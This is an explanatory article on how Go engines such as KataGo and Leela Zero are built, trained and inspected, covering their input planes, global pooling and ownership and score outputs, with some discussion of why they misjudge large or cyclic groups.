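# What Go-playing neural networks represent, and why they misjudge cyclic groups

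## Go, its engines and the ways to look inside them

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and try to surround more of the board than the opponent. Human champions beat Go programs without much trouble until 2015. Neural networks now play better than any person, but they can still lose a large group of stones that an amateur would save. The best-known case is the cyclic group, which loops around enemy stones and connects back to itself.

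Go networks are small by current standards, and several have public weights. The rules of Go are exact, so a researcher can compare what a network has computed with what is true on the board. These properties make the networks good for studying what a superhuman system represents internally and what has gone wrong when it blunders.

### The rules, on a small board

Most of the vocabulary fits on a five-by-five board. X marks Black's stones, O marks White's, and a dot is an empty point.

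```
    A B C D E
 5  X X O . .
 4  X X O . .
 3  . X O O O
 2  . X O . .
 1  . X O O X
```

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and are captured together. Diagonal contact doesn't count. Black has two groups here, seven stones on the left and a single stone at E1. An empty point next to a group is a liberty. The seven stones have three liberties (A1, A2 and A3) and the single stone has one (E2). A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move by playing there. If White plays E2, the stone at E1 has no liberties and comes off the board.

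White has walled in the seven stones on the left, so they must survive on the three empty points in the corner. If Black moves first and plays A2, the space splits into two points, A1 and A3. Each is an eye, an empty space enclosed by the group, and a group with two eyes is permanently safe. White would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a white stone in either one has no liberties and captures nothing.

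If White plays A2 first, Black's group is lost. If Black then plays A1 to attack White's stone, Black's only remaining liberty is A3, and White plays there and captures all eight stones. If Black plays A3 instead, White captures the group by playing A1. If Black waits, White still captures it a few moves later. Go players use the term "life and death" for the question of whether a group survives under best play. Here, a single move at A2 decides the outcome for both the group and the whole board.

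A ladder needs more room. In the next diagram Black has been chasing a white stone that started at C3.

```
    A B C D E F G
 7  . . . . . X .
 6  . . . . X O O
 5  . . . X O O X
 4  . . X O O X .
 3  . X O O X . .
 2  . . X X . . .
 1  . . . . . . .
```

Each time White extended, the group had two liberties, and Black filled one to give atari again. The chase went up the board in a staircase to the edge, and Black can now capture eight stones by playing G7. If a white stone had been at F6 from the start, White would have connected to it on reaching F5, gained three liberties and escaped. Such a stone is called a ladder breaker. On a full-size board it may be a dozen lines away from where the chase begins, so a network has to combine information from two distant places to judge a ladder.

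The ko rule prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, so a player sometimes cannot recapture immediately.

The engines discussed here train under the Tromp-Taylor rules or close variants of them, a short rule set that leaves nothing to the players' agreement. It uses area scoring, in which a player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that connects, through empty points, only to their stones. Suppose that on the five-by-five board Black plays A2, White captures at E2 and both players pass. Black has eight stones and two eyes, for 10 points, and White has nine stones and six empty points, for 15. If White passes instead of capturing, the stone at E1 scores for Black, D2 and E2 score for nobody because they touch both colours, and White leads only 12 to 11. Two people would agree that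 the stone at E1 was dead and remove it, but under Tromp-Taylor White has to use a move to capture it. The second player also receives compensation, called komi, which is typically 7.5 points.

### How an engine chooses a move and how it learns

AlphaZero-style engines, named after a program from the company DeepMind, now dominate Go. They combine a neural network with a tree search.

The network takes a board position as input. A trunk, the stack of layers that all the outputs share, turns the position into internal features, which are stored as channels. Each channel is a board-sized grid of numbers, so a layer with 256 channels has 256 numbers for every point on the board. Two heads process the trunk's output. The policy head assigns a probability to each possible next move (361 points plus the option to pass), and the value head estimates who will win. The network does all this in a single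 pass through its layers, without explicitly trying out moves.

The search does the trying-out. It grows a tree of positions from the current one, going down the most promising branch each time and adding one new position at the end. The number of positions it examines before choosing a move is the number of visits, and more visits make for stronger play. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced the engine KataGo, gives the rule for picking a branch. At each step the search takes the move c with the highest value of

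PUCT(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total visits to all the moves) / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions found so far beyond that move, P(c) is the probability from the policy head and N(c) is the number of visits the move has already had. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy head likes and the search has neglected. Take a position with 100 visits. A move with V = 0.60, P = 0.5 and 80 visits scores about 0.67. Its rival has V = 0.55, P = 0.1 and only 4 visits, which comes to 0.77, so the search looks at the rival next.

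The search therefore depends on the network's evaluations and move probabilities. It can correct the network's mistakes, but some only after a very large number of visits. For a move with no visits yet, the 2020 version of KataGo sets V(c) to the evaluation of the current position minus a penalty of up to 0.2. If the policy head gives the right move a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other moves have about the same value as the position itself, the second term needs roughly three million visits to offset that penalty.

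Training starts from random play and uses no human games. The engine plays itself, and each recorded position yields two lessons. For the policy head, the target is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. For the value head, the target is who went on to win. The main part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is in Wu's version

L = −1.5 × Σ z log ẑ − Σ π log π̂

with z the actual result, π the search's distribution over moves, and ẑ and π̂ the network's predictions of them. (A further term keeps the weights small, and KataGo adds others for extra outputs such as ownership, a prediction of who will hold each point at the end.) Because the search has looked ahead, its choices are usually better than the policy head's first guess. Training the policy to copy them moves some of that lookahead into the network, the next search starts from better guesses, and the cycle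 repeats.

The policy and value heads benefit from different kinds of self-play. A game gives the policy head many moves to copy but the value head only one result, so the value head is short of data and would gain from many quick games. The policy head, however, needs deep searches that depart from its own guesses. As a compromise, Wu had KataGo run a full search on a quarter of the turns, at first up to 600 positions and later 1,000, and a fast search of 100 to 200 positions on the rest. KataGo recorded only the full searches for training.

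Self-play also has to find moves that the network doesn't already rate highly. As in AlphaZero, a quarter of the probability at the root of the search is random noise. Wu noticed in informal tests that this was not always enough, because a good move could get a bad first evaluation and the search would then drop it. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits on any move at the root that has received one, and removes the surplus from the training target if the move turns out badly. This helps when a good move looks bad at first, but it helps less when the value head stays wrong for many moves in a row.

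### From AlphaGo to KataGo

DeepMind, which Google had acquired in 2014, developed AlphaGo. In October 2015 AlphaGo won all five games against the European champion Fan Hui, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap (Fortune, 2016). In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only from self-play and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind has not made either network public.

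Others had to rebuild the method. Leela Zero, a volunteer project, followed the AlphaGo Zero design almost exactly. It ran self-play on its contributors' computers for years and stopped in 2021. Facebook (2018) built its own version, ELF OpenGo, and released the trained model and the code. ELF OpenGo beat the April 2018 version of Leela Zero by 198 games to 2 and won all 14 of its games against four top-30 professionals.

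KataGo greatly reduced the computation the method needed. By Wu's figures, ELF OpenGo took the equivalent of about 74 years of training on a single graphics processor, and KataGo surpassed it after 1.4 years, or 19 days on fewer than 30 processors. The saving came partly from general improvements to training and partly from building in some knowledge of Go. A public run has continued the training since November 2020. According to KataGo's training site, about 1,500 contributors have supplied more than 106 million games, and 958 networks have been uploaded.

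Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a network, has to use the open engines because researchers need the weights to record the activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a position), overwrite some of them and see what changes. KataGo is stronger than Leela Zero and has more outputs to compare with the truth, but its input already includes some hand-coded facts, such as liberties and ladders. Leela Zero's input is little more than the stones, so any notion of a ladder inside it comes from training.

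### How strong the engines are in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo by two games to one. He had a two-stone handicap, meaning that he began with two black stones on the board before White's first move. People have not caught up with the engine, though a reader could easily conclude that they have from headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

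Shin lost the first game badly but won the second by 4.5 points on 19 July. In *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 천 (2026) reported in the Segye Ilbo that this was the first time any professional had beaten KataGo in an official game, including games with a two-stone handicap. Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points on 21 July. The Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (서울신문, 2026) credits his plan of avoiding fights and collecting territory, which is sound handicap strategy and unrelated to the cyclic weakness.

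The time limits also favoured Shin. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours a game plus extra periods of 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. The same report values his two-stone handicap at about 17 points. Both of Shin's winning margins were smaller than that, so by this rough measure KataGo gained ground even in the games it lost, by about 12 points in the second and 5 or 6 in the third. Lee Sedol lost 1–4 on even terms in 2016 and Ke Jie, then China's best player, lost 0–3 in 2017, and no one now proposes another even match. Shin received a handicap because people can no longer compete with the top engines without one, according to Go Magic's course page *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

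The engines have improved since then. Eight days after the last game, the KataGo project released its first official version to support transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Self-play began to switch to them in late August, and a transformer is now the highest-rated network on KataGo's training site.

The engines are still imperfect. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) built a set of endgame puzzles to compare KataGo with perfect play, using a solver that can compute the exact score and every optimal move for each puzzle. Such a comparison needs positions simple enough to solve. Nobody has a complete solution for a large group in the middle of a full board, though it is often easy to see that the group has one liberty left.

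### Reading a network and tampering with it

Two methods come up again and again in research on these networks, and they answer different questions.

A probe is a small model trained on a frozen network's activations. To test whether a network represents atari, a researcher collects thousands of positions, labels every group as in atari or not, runs the positions through the network and saves the activations at some layer. The probe, often just a weighted sum of the channels, learns to predict the labels from those activations. If it does well on positions it was not trained on, a simple model can read the information from that layer. Because the board position already determines which groups are in atari, the researcher also trains probes on the raw input and on an untrained network's activations. If either of these does just as well, the original probe has not detected anything that training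 added.

Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that the network uses the information. A layer might hold two numbers for a group, h₁ and h₂, where h₂ is 1 if the group is in atari and 0 otherwise, while the later layers compute the value as 3h₁. A probe could then read atari from h₂ without error, but changing h₂ would not change the value. Real networks have hundreds of channels, which leaves room for many such by-products. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form too complex for a simple model to read.

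Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. The researcher runs the network on two positions that differ in one respect, such as a ladder with and without a breaker. The researcher then reruns it on the ladder without the breaker, replacing some of its activations, perhaps one channel at one layer, with those from the other position. Suppose the policy head gives the escaping move 2% without the breaker and 62% with it, and the patch alone raises it from 2% to 50%. The patch then reproduces 48 of the 60 percentage points, or 80% of the effect, so the later layers rely on that channel when they judge this ladder.

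A patching result holds only for the pairs of positions tested, and if the two positions in a pair differ in more than one respect, it's unclear which difference the channel carried. Patching also puts the network in a mixed state that may never arise from a real board, so its output can be misleading. And patching can show that a channel matters without showing what it represents. The strongest evidence comes from combining methods. A probe or direct inspection suggests what a channel encodes, and patching shows that changing the channel changes the output.

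## What a Go network is given and how far information travels

A Go network receives the board as a stack of planes, which are board-sized grids of numbers. Leela Zero's planes hold little more than the stones, while AlphaGo's and KataGo's also include facts that ordinary code has computed. This difference affects what a researcher can conclude from finding a concept inside the network.

### The input planes

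Leela Zero's documentation lists 18 planes. Eight show the stones of the player to move, in the current position and the seven before it, and eight show the opponent's stones at the same times. An entry is 1 if the point has such a stone and 0 if it doesn't. The other two planes each have the same value at every point. One is all ones when Black is to move, and the other is all ones when White is. The network needs the player's colour because White receives komi. It needs the past positions because a single position doesn't show which captures the ko rule forbids.

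AlphaGo Zero had only one plane for the colour, for a total of 17. Leela Zero's extra plane fixes a problem at the edge of the board. To process a point on the edge, the network needs numbers for the points beyond it, and these are usually set to zero. But zero also stands for an empty point, as Clark and Storkey (2014) pointed out in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, so the edge looks like open board to the first layer. AlphaGo Zero's colour plane marked the edge on Black's turns, when it dropped from one to zero there, but not on White's turns, when it was zero everywhere. Leela Zero's pair always includes a plane of ones, which marks the edge on every turn.

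The original AlphaGo used far more planes, with 48 for the policy network and 49 for the value network (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). According to Wu, KataGo has 18 planes, the same number as Leela Zero, but their contents are very different.

| Information | Leela Zero | AlphaGo | KataGo (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones now | 2 | 3 (own, opponent's, empty) | 2 |
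| History | 14 (seven earlier positions) | 8 (turns since each move) | 5 (last five moves) |
| Liberties of each stone's group | none | 8 (one to seven, eight or more) | 3 (exactly one, two, three) |
| Captures and liberties that would follow a move | none | 24 | none |
| Ladders | none | 2 (moves that capture, moves that escape) | 4 (stones a ladder can capture now, one turn ago and two turns ago; moves that capture) |
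| Forbidden or senseless moves | none | 1 (legal and doesn't fill an own eye) | 1 (forbidden by ko) |
| Permanently safe areas | none | none | 2 (one per player) |
| Side to move | 2 | 1 (value network only) | none |
| Constant planes | none | 2 (all ones, all zeros) | 1 (points on the board) |
| Total | 18 | 48 or 49 | 18 |

KataGo also takes ten numbers that describe the game as a whole. Five record which of the last five moves were passes, two give the ko rule, and the other three cover komi, whether players may capture their own stones, and whether komi and the board size together are odd or even.

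The liberty planes are easiest to follow on the five-by-five position from earlier.

```
    A B C D E
 5  X X O . .
 4  X X O . .
 3  . X O O O
 2  . X O . .
 1  . X O O X
```

The black stone at E1 has one liberty, so it gets a 1 on KataGo's one-liberty plane. Each of Black's seven stones on the left gets a 1 on the three-liberty plane. White's group has five liberties (D2, E2, D4, E4 and D5), so it gets no mark on any of the three planes, and neither would a group with fifteen. KataGo's input therefore marks which groups are in atari, whatever their size and shape, but the network has to compute any liberty count above three. AlphaGo's planes would distinguish five liberties from six, but not eight from fifteen.

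The planes for safe areas mark only pass-alive areas, which a player would keep even while passing on every turn. Black's corner in the diagram qualifies only once Black has played A2 and made two eyes. Most living groups in a real game have room for two eyes but haven't made them yet, so the planes leave those groups blank.

### Finding a concept that was already in the input

A probe that detects atari from KataGo's trunk with 99% accuracy would be almost no evidence of what KataGo learned, because an input plane already marks stones with one liberty and the later layers could have just passed that information along. The same is true of simple ladders. In AlphaGo it is true to some extent even of eyes, since one of the input planes excludes moves that fill the player's own eyes.

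Probing KataGo is more informative when the target is a fact that its input leaves out, such as whether a group with five liberties and no finished eyes will survive. Many more targets are informative for Leela Zero, but probes of its activations still need to be compared with a probe on the raw input.

A network can also be given a fact and not use it. Before KataGo, Wu trained a series of networks to predict the moves of strong human players, and published the results in 2017 and 2018 under his GitHub name, lightvector. When he added the outcome of ladders to the input, the networks handled most ladders well. But in some test positions they still predicted running from a ladder that the input marked as working. Wu attributed this to a lack of examples in the training games, since professionals rarely get into such positions. A probe would easily have found the ladder's outcome in these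 networks, even in the positions where they didn't use it. To find out whether a network uses a supplied fact, a researcher can change the input plane that encodes it, keep the stones the same, and see whether the output changes.

### What the extra inputs are worth

Wu measured the value of KataGo's computed inputs by training a version without them. This version still received the stones, the previous moves and the rules, but not the liberties, ladders, pass-alive areas or the odd-or-even number. After about two days of training, it was rated 1168 Elo, against 1329 for the full version, a gap at which the stronger side would win about 72% of games. Wu estimated that training to 1168 Elo took 1.55 times as long without the computed inputs.

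The figure slightly overstates the effect of the inputs, because the same run also dropped two small changes to passing that speed up the end of games. Wu removed everything at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the liberty and ladder inputs each contributed. The result is consistent with AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero, which became very strong without such inputs. A rating also averages over whole games, so it would barely change because of errors confined to rare positions, such as the miscounted liberties of large groups in networks without liberty inputs.

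Two older experiments isolated the effect of liberty inputs on networks that predicted human moves. Without planes for one, two, and three or more liberties, the accuracy of Clark and Storkey's small network fell from 36.77% to 35.65%. Silver and colleagues added eight liberty planes to the inputs of a larger network that otherwise received only the stones and move history, and its accuracy stayed at 54.7%. However, its win rate against AlphaGo's standard policy network, when it chose moves without search, rose from 30% to 38%. One plausible explanation is that a larger network can count liberties well enough to predict most human moves, but still makes occasional mistakes that lose games. The two networks differed in other ways, including their access to past moves, so the comparison is only suggestive.

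### One point per convolution

Leela Zero and the 2020 version of KataGo process their planes with convolutions. A 3×3 convolution computes a new number for each point as a weighted sum of the old numbers in every channel at that point and its eight neighbours. It uses the same weights everywhere on the board, with a separate set for each new channel. Each convolution therefore lets a stone affect numbers at most one point further away, including diagonally.

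The trunk consists mainly of residual blocks. An ordinary block applies two 3×3 convolutions and adds the result to the block's input, so information can move two points per block and can also stay where it is. After b blocks the reach is

R = r + 2b

where r is the reach of the first convolution, before the blocks. It is 1 in Leela Zero, which starts with a 3×3 convolution, and 2 in KataGo, which starts with a 5×5 one.

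Convolutions take eight blocks in KataGo and nine in Leela Zero to carry information from a stone at A1, in the bottom left corner, to T19, in the top right. (Go boards skip the letter I, so T is the 19th column.) A convolution covers diagonal neighbours, so the distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, which are both 18. KataGo's first convolution carries information from A1 as far as C3. The first block takes it to E5, and the next seven take it to G7, J9, L11, N13, P15, R17 and T19. In Leela Zero, it has only reached S18 after eight blocks.

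This arithmetic covers information passing locally through the trunk. Leela Zero's policy head ends with a fully connected layer, which can combine numbers from every point on the board, but only after the trunk has finished. The move probabilities must also add up to one, so a very high score for a move in one corner lowers the probability of every other move. Neither helps the trunk compute how the two corners affect each other.

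The convolutions in AlphaGo's policy network couldn't carry information between opposite corners. Silver and colleagues gave it one 5×5 layer and eleven 3×3 layers, so information could travel at most 13 lines in each direction. Its evaluation of a corner move could therefore draw on the input at only 14 × 14 = 196 of the 361 points. The computed input planes partly made up for this, because ordinary code reads a ladder across the whole board. A ladder breaker 16 lines away could therefore change the input at the point where the ladder began.

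Wu trained KataGo at four sizes, with 6, 10, 15 and 20 blocks. If all the blocks were ordinary, information could travel 14, 22, 32 and 42 points respectively. In the 6-block network, it could not get from one corner to the opposite one. In the 10-block network it would arrive with two blocks left to use it, and in the 20-block network with twelve.

Networks use information less reliably when it comes from near the limit of their reach. In the lightvector experiments, Wu trained some networks only to identify groups caught in ladders. Networks with three or four blocks could identify ladders about 10 points long, close to their theoretical maximum. Near that limit, however, their confidence in a working ladder was sometimes only 70%, compared with more than 95% for shorter ones.

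Facts about a group may have to take a longer route, along its stones. If a black group runs up the left edge from A1 to A19 and then along the top to T19, its ends are 18 points apart for a convolution but 36 steps apart along the stones. A network that passes a fact from stone to stone, such as that there is an eye at one end, needs about 17 of KataGo's blocks to get it to the other end. A network could use a cleverer method, but this is the simplest one that keeps track of which stones are connected.

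The lightvector page shows a failure of this kind in a test position where the opponent destroys an eye at the lower end of a long group, which must then make another at S19 to live. The network suggested S19 when the destroyed eye was close enough, but not when Wu moved it further away. He attributed this to the network having too few convolutional layers.

### Global pooling

KataGo has a faster way to move information across the board. In two or three of the trunk's blocks, spaced at regular intervals, it summarises some channels over the whole board and adds the summary back at every point. Wu calls this global pooling. In the 20-block network, which has 256 channels, a pooling block works as follows.

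1. The first 3×3 convolution produces 256 channels, as in an ordinary block. The block uses 64 of them for pooling.
2. It rescales those 64 channels and replaces any negative numbers with zero. For each channel it then computes the mean over the board, the same mean multiplied by (board width − 14)/10, and the maximum. The multiplier lets one network adapt to different board sizes, and on a 19×19 board it is 0.5. This step gives 3 × 64 = 192 numbers.
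3. A fully connected layer turns the 192 numbers into 192 weighted sums, one for each channel that the block didn't pool.
4. The block adds each sum to its channel, at every point on the board. It then applies the second convolution and adds its own input as usual.

For one of the 192 unpooled channels, with X(p) as its number at point p, step 4 amounts to

X′(p) = X(p) + Σⱼ (uⱼ × meanⱼ + vⱼ × 0.5 × meanⱼ + wⱼ × maxⱼ)

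on a 19×19 board. The sum runs over the 64 pooled channels, and u, v and w are weights that the network learns. The added amount doesn't depend on p, so distance no longer matters.

A ko fight shows why this helps. A player whom the ko rule stops from recapturing usually plays a ko threat first, a move elsewhere on the board that would do serious damage if the opponent ignored it. The best threat may be in the opposite corner. Suppose a pooled channel is 1 at the ko and 0 everywhere else. Its mean is 1/361, or about 0.003, but its maximum is 1. If the weight on the maximum is 2, the block adds about 2 to the receiving channel at all 361 points, and the next layers can favour threats anywhere on the board. The mean is more useful for quantities that add up across the board, such as each player's territory.

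The lightvector page gives some evidence that networks use pooling in this way. Wu looked at 16 pooled channels in the policy head of a network trained on human moves. One was strongly active at ko fights, four tracked the phase of the game, four marked urgent or weak areas, and two covered the areas each player controlled. The other five were active near the latest moves, and he couldn't explain why. Just after a capture in a ko, the network suggested threats too far away for convolutions to reach easily, and it stopped suggesting them when there was no ko. Wu interpreted the channels from pictures. He didn't report overwriting the ko channel to see whether the threats disappeared, so the channel's role in producing them is a reasonable inference.

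Pooling made KataGo clearly stronger. Wu removed it from the trunk and the policy head (except for the pass move, which has no point on the board and depends on the pooled numbers). Without it, the rating after two days was 1153 Elo instead of 1329, a slightly larger loss than from removing the computed inputs. The gap was small early in training and grew later.

Wu kept the pooling in the value head, but there it replaces the maximum with the mean scaled by another multiplier that depends on the board size. On a 19×19 board, all three numbers for a channel are therefore multiples of the same mean, and the 20-block network estimates who will win from the board-wide averages of just 48 channels. A feature that covers a group of 60 stones changes such an average ten times as much as an equally strong feature that covers 6.

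Pooling discards location. If a pooled channel detects two eyes somewhere on the board, every group receives the same signal, including groups with no eyes. Information about one group still has to travel by the local route, unless the network can pool over that group alone.

Wu tried the second option in the lightvector experiments, with a layer that takes the maximum over each connected group. The network then found S19 from any distance, as long as the stones were solidly connected. He also tried dilated convolutions, which sample nine points spaced two or three apart instead of nine adjacent ones. These let a five-block network solve several problems with distant eyes and liberties that an ordinary one had failed. (Attention layers, which the newer KataGo networks use, go further and let any two points exchange information in one step.)

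Neither change made the networks much stronger. With one block of group pooling, the new network won 292 of 600 games against the old one. Dilated convolutions gained about 20 Elo, which is no more than the variation between training runs. Wu suggested that the positions these changes fixed might be too rare to matter much, or that group pooling might have made the network worse at something else. If rarity is the reason, a network can misjudge long groups badly and still be almost as strong in ordinary play.

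## KataGo's predictions of ownership, score and future moves

The value head gives one estimate for the whole board, so it can't show which group a network has misjudged. KataGo has several extra outputs that give more detail. The most useful is ownership, which predicts who will hold each point at the end of the game. Researchers can use it to see how KataGo evaluates each group without training a probe. Wu added most of the extra outputs because they speed up learning.

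### Ownership

The training target for ownership comes from the end of the self-play game. Wu sets it to 1 for a point that the player to move ends up owning, 0 for one that the opponent owns and 0.5 for one that neither owns. Every recorded position from a game gets the same final map as its target. This requires games to reach the end, so KataGo doesn't resign in self-play. Once a player's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo searches less on each move and records fewer positions.

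The loss is the prediction error at each point, added up over the board:

L = −(1.5 / b²) × Σ [o log ô + (1 − o) log(1 − ô)]

Here b is the width of the board, o is the target and ô is the predicted probability that the player to move will own the point. On a 19×19 board each point has a weight of 1.5/361, or about 0.004. These weights add up to 1.5, the same factor as on the win-or-loss term, so the ownership map would count as much as the result if the average point were as hard to predict as the result. Wu mostly guessed the weights of the extra terms and didn't tune them carefully, aiming for each term to have between a tenth and two fifths of the effect of the main terms.

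The ownership head is very small. In the 20-block network, one layer condenses the trunk's 256 channels to 48. For each point, the head then takes a weighted sum of the 48 numbers at that point and maps it to the range from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the player to move is certain to own the point, and −1 means the opponent is. A value of v gives the player to move a probability of (1 + v)/2 of owning the point, so 0.2 means 60%.

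The five-by-five position from earlier has a safe group, a dead one and an unsettled one. The ownership values on the right are invented, and positive numbers favour Black.

```
    A B C D E           A      B      C      D      E
 5  X X O . .     5   +0.20  +0.20  -1.00  -1.00  -1.00
 4  X X O . .     4   +0.20  +0.20  -1.00  -1.00  -1.00
 3  . X O O O     3   +0.20  +0.20  -1.00  -1.00  -1.00
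 2  . X O . .     2   +0.20  +0.20  -1.00  -0.95  -0.95
 1  . X O O X     1   +0.20  +0.20  -1.00  -1.00  -0.90
```

White's group is safe, so its points are all at −1. When the map assigns a stone's point to the other player, the network predicts that the stone will die. The black stone at E1 is on a point at −0.90, which means that White has a 95% chance of owning that point in the end. In the other 5% of games, White never captures the stone and D2 and E2 belong to nobody, so those two points are at −0.95. Black's group on the left is unsettled, and Black has a 60% chance of keeping each of its ten points.

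Adding up the points gives a predicted score. The left side contributes 10 × 0.20 = 2, White's stones and the upper right corner contribute −12, D2 and E2 contribute −1.9, and E1 contributes −0.9. The total is −12.8, so White leads by about 13 points before komi.

Hardly any game from this position would end with that score, because Black's group lives or dies as a whole and White wins by either 5 points or 25. The map gives an average for each point but doesn't show which points change hands together. Because the ten points on the left are one group, the standard deviation of their total is 9.8 points, compared with 3.1 if each point were decided independently.

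The 60% is also wrong, no matter whose turn it is. The first move at A2 settles the group's fate, so a perfect reader would put the ten points at +1 or −1. On a full-size board, an intermediate value is often reasonable because the player to move may have a bigger move elsewhere. A researcher who sees 0.2 on a group therefore has to determine whether its fate is undecided or the network has failed to read the position.

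Real ownership maps also reflect moves that nobody has played yet. Wu, posting on a Go forum as lightvector, shared maps from an early 15-block network in *Predicted ownership heatmaps*. One showed a corner with a single black stone on the third line from one edge and the fourth from the other. Most of the corner leaned towards Black, but the empty point E17 leaned towards White. Wu explained that White often approaches the corner at E17 and that the stone usually survives. In another corner, White was more likely to end up with the 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges, than with the 2-2 point, which is deeper in the corner. White's usual invasion starts at the 3-3 point, and Black sometimes keeps the 2-2 point even when the invading stone lives.

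### Why the map speeds up learning

Suppose the five-by-five game ends with Black's group dead. White would have won either way, so if the value head already predicted a white win, its prediction needs no correction, even though the network misjudged a group worth ten points. But the ownership prediction was off by 0.6 at each of those ten points and by very little elsewhere, so training on the ownership target mainly changes how the network evaluates that group.

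In a closer game the result would depend on the group's fate, but it still wouldn't show where the mistake was. A network trained only on results could respond to a loss by lowering its evaluation of some other group on the board, and it takes many games for such false corrections to cancel out. Wu thinks this is probably why predicting ownership helps. He suggests that, in general, when a quantity is a sum or a logical combination of smaller events, a network should learn faster if it also has to predict those events.

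The 361 ownership labels from a finished game are not independent, however, because neighbouring points usually have the same owner and all the stones of a group live or die together. A game provides closer to one independent training signal for each group and each area of territory, which is still far more than one per game.

To measure the benefit, Wu trained a version of KataGo without the ownership and score targets. After about two days it was rated 1139 Elo, against 1329 for the full version, a gap at which the full version would win about 75% of games. Wu estimated that training to 1139 Elo took 1.65 times as long without the two targets. This was the largest slowdown among the six components he removed, compared with 1.60 for global pooling. The full version kept its advantage to the end of the runs, when the networks were about as strong as human professionals.

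Wu removed both targets at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. His explanation fits the result, but he didn't test it directly. One test would be to train a network on the score alone, which gives richer feedback than a win or loss but doesn't locate the mistake.

### The final score

Wu warned on the forum that adding up an ownership map is a poor way to predict the score. If the value at every intersection of a 19×19 board is off by 0.02 in the same direction (one percentage point of probability), the total is off by about 7 points. KataGo has separate outputs for the score.

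The main one is a probability for each possible final score, 842 of them in all, from −420.5 to 420.5. It has two loss terms:

L₁ = −0.02 × log p̂(s)

L₂ = 0.02 × Σ (F(x) − F̂(x))²

In the first, s is the actual final score and p̂(s) is the probability the network gave it. In the second, F̂(x) is the predicted probability of a score below x, and F(x) is 1 if the actual score was below x and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all possible scores.

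L₁ depends only on the probability the network gives to the true score. If the network puts all its probability on 5.5, L₁ is just as large when the true score is 7.5 as when it is 55.5. L₂ increases with the distance between the predicted and true scores. F and F̂ differ at two scores in the first case and at fifty in the second, so L₂ is 0.04 in the first and 1.0 in the second. Together, the two losses train the network to predict close to the true score and then to predict it exactly.

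In the five-by-five example, the distribution should have one peak near −5 and another near −25, which an average would hide. The distribution also gives almost no probability to about half of the possible scores, because almost every point on a finished board belongs to one player or the other, and a point that changes hands shifts the score difference by two. KataGo's score head receives an input that indicates which half.

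Two more outputs give the mean and the standard deviation of the distribution. They are trained to match the values implied by the network's own distribution, with a loss weight of 0.004 each, so they add no new information about the game. They are included for convenience, because the engine often needs these two numbers.

The engine needs them because KataGo plays for points as well as for the win. Its search counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and adds

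c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

where x is the final score, x₀ is the score that the network predicted at the start of the search and b is the width of the board. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. On a 19×19 board with c at 0.4, finishing 19 points better than predicted adds 0.2, a tenth of the difference between winning and losing. The curve flattens further out, so KataGo has little reason to gamble on a huge margin.

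The predicted mean score confused some players who used KataGo to review their games. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu discussed a position in which a safe move loses the game by about 4 points. KataGo instead plays a complicated move that occasionally wins but usually loses by much more, for an average of −20. If an earlier endgame mistake lost exactly 4 points and turned an even game into this one, the mean would fall by 20, and a player would conclude that the mistake lost 20 points.

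Wu proposed a different target, the score lead, which is the number of points by which komi would have to change to make the game even. In this position the lead is −4. If Black passes on the first move of a game, the mean falls by about 20 points, while the lead should fall by about 14, twice the komi that KataGo considers fair. Wu expected the new target to reduce self-play efficiency by several percent. A released version of KataGo included it by 24 January 2020, according to *KataGo V1.3* (2020).

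Search can partly restore the old behaviour. If the search tree already contains the complicated move, KataGo includes the positions after it in its average, and the reported lead moves towards −20.

### The opponent's reply and the later outputs

The policy head has a second set of move probabilities, for the opponent's next turn. The target is the distribution over moves that the search produces on that turn, and the loss is

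L = −0.15 × Σ π log π̂

with π the search's distribution and π̂ the network's prediction. Wu took the idea from Darkforest, an earlier Facebook program that learned from human games. KataGo never uses this output to choose a move.

The output predicts a reply to a move that hasn't been played yet, so it depends on the network's prediction for the current turn. In the five-by-five position with Black to move, a good network would favour A2 for Black and then E2 for White, which would capture the stone at E1. If the network predicted A2 as White's reply instead, it would be giving a high probability to Black playing elsewhere and losing the corner.

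Without the reply target, KataGo reached 1255 Elo instead of 1329, and training took 1.30 times as long. The difference was small at first and grew during the run. Wu describes the target as regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in its limited training data. The credit argument for ownership applies less well here, since the reply isn't part of the game's result.

KataGo's 2020 networks had four outputs for how much the search's evaluation would vary, but Wu gave them almost no weight in training. A later version has outputs for two short-term errors, one for the winning chance and one for the score, which KataGo's *Releases* describes as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty about a position. A low value doesn't guarantee an accurate evaluation, because the network has had little chance to learn that its evaluations are unreliable in the kinds of positions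 that self-play rarely produces.

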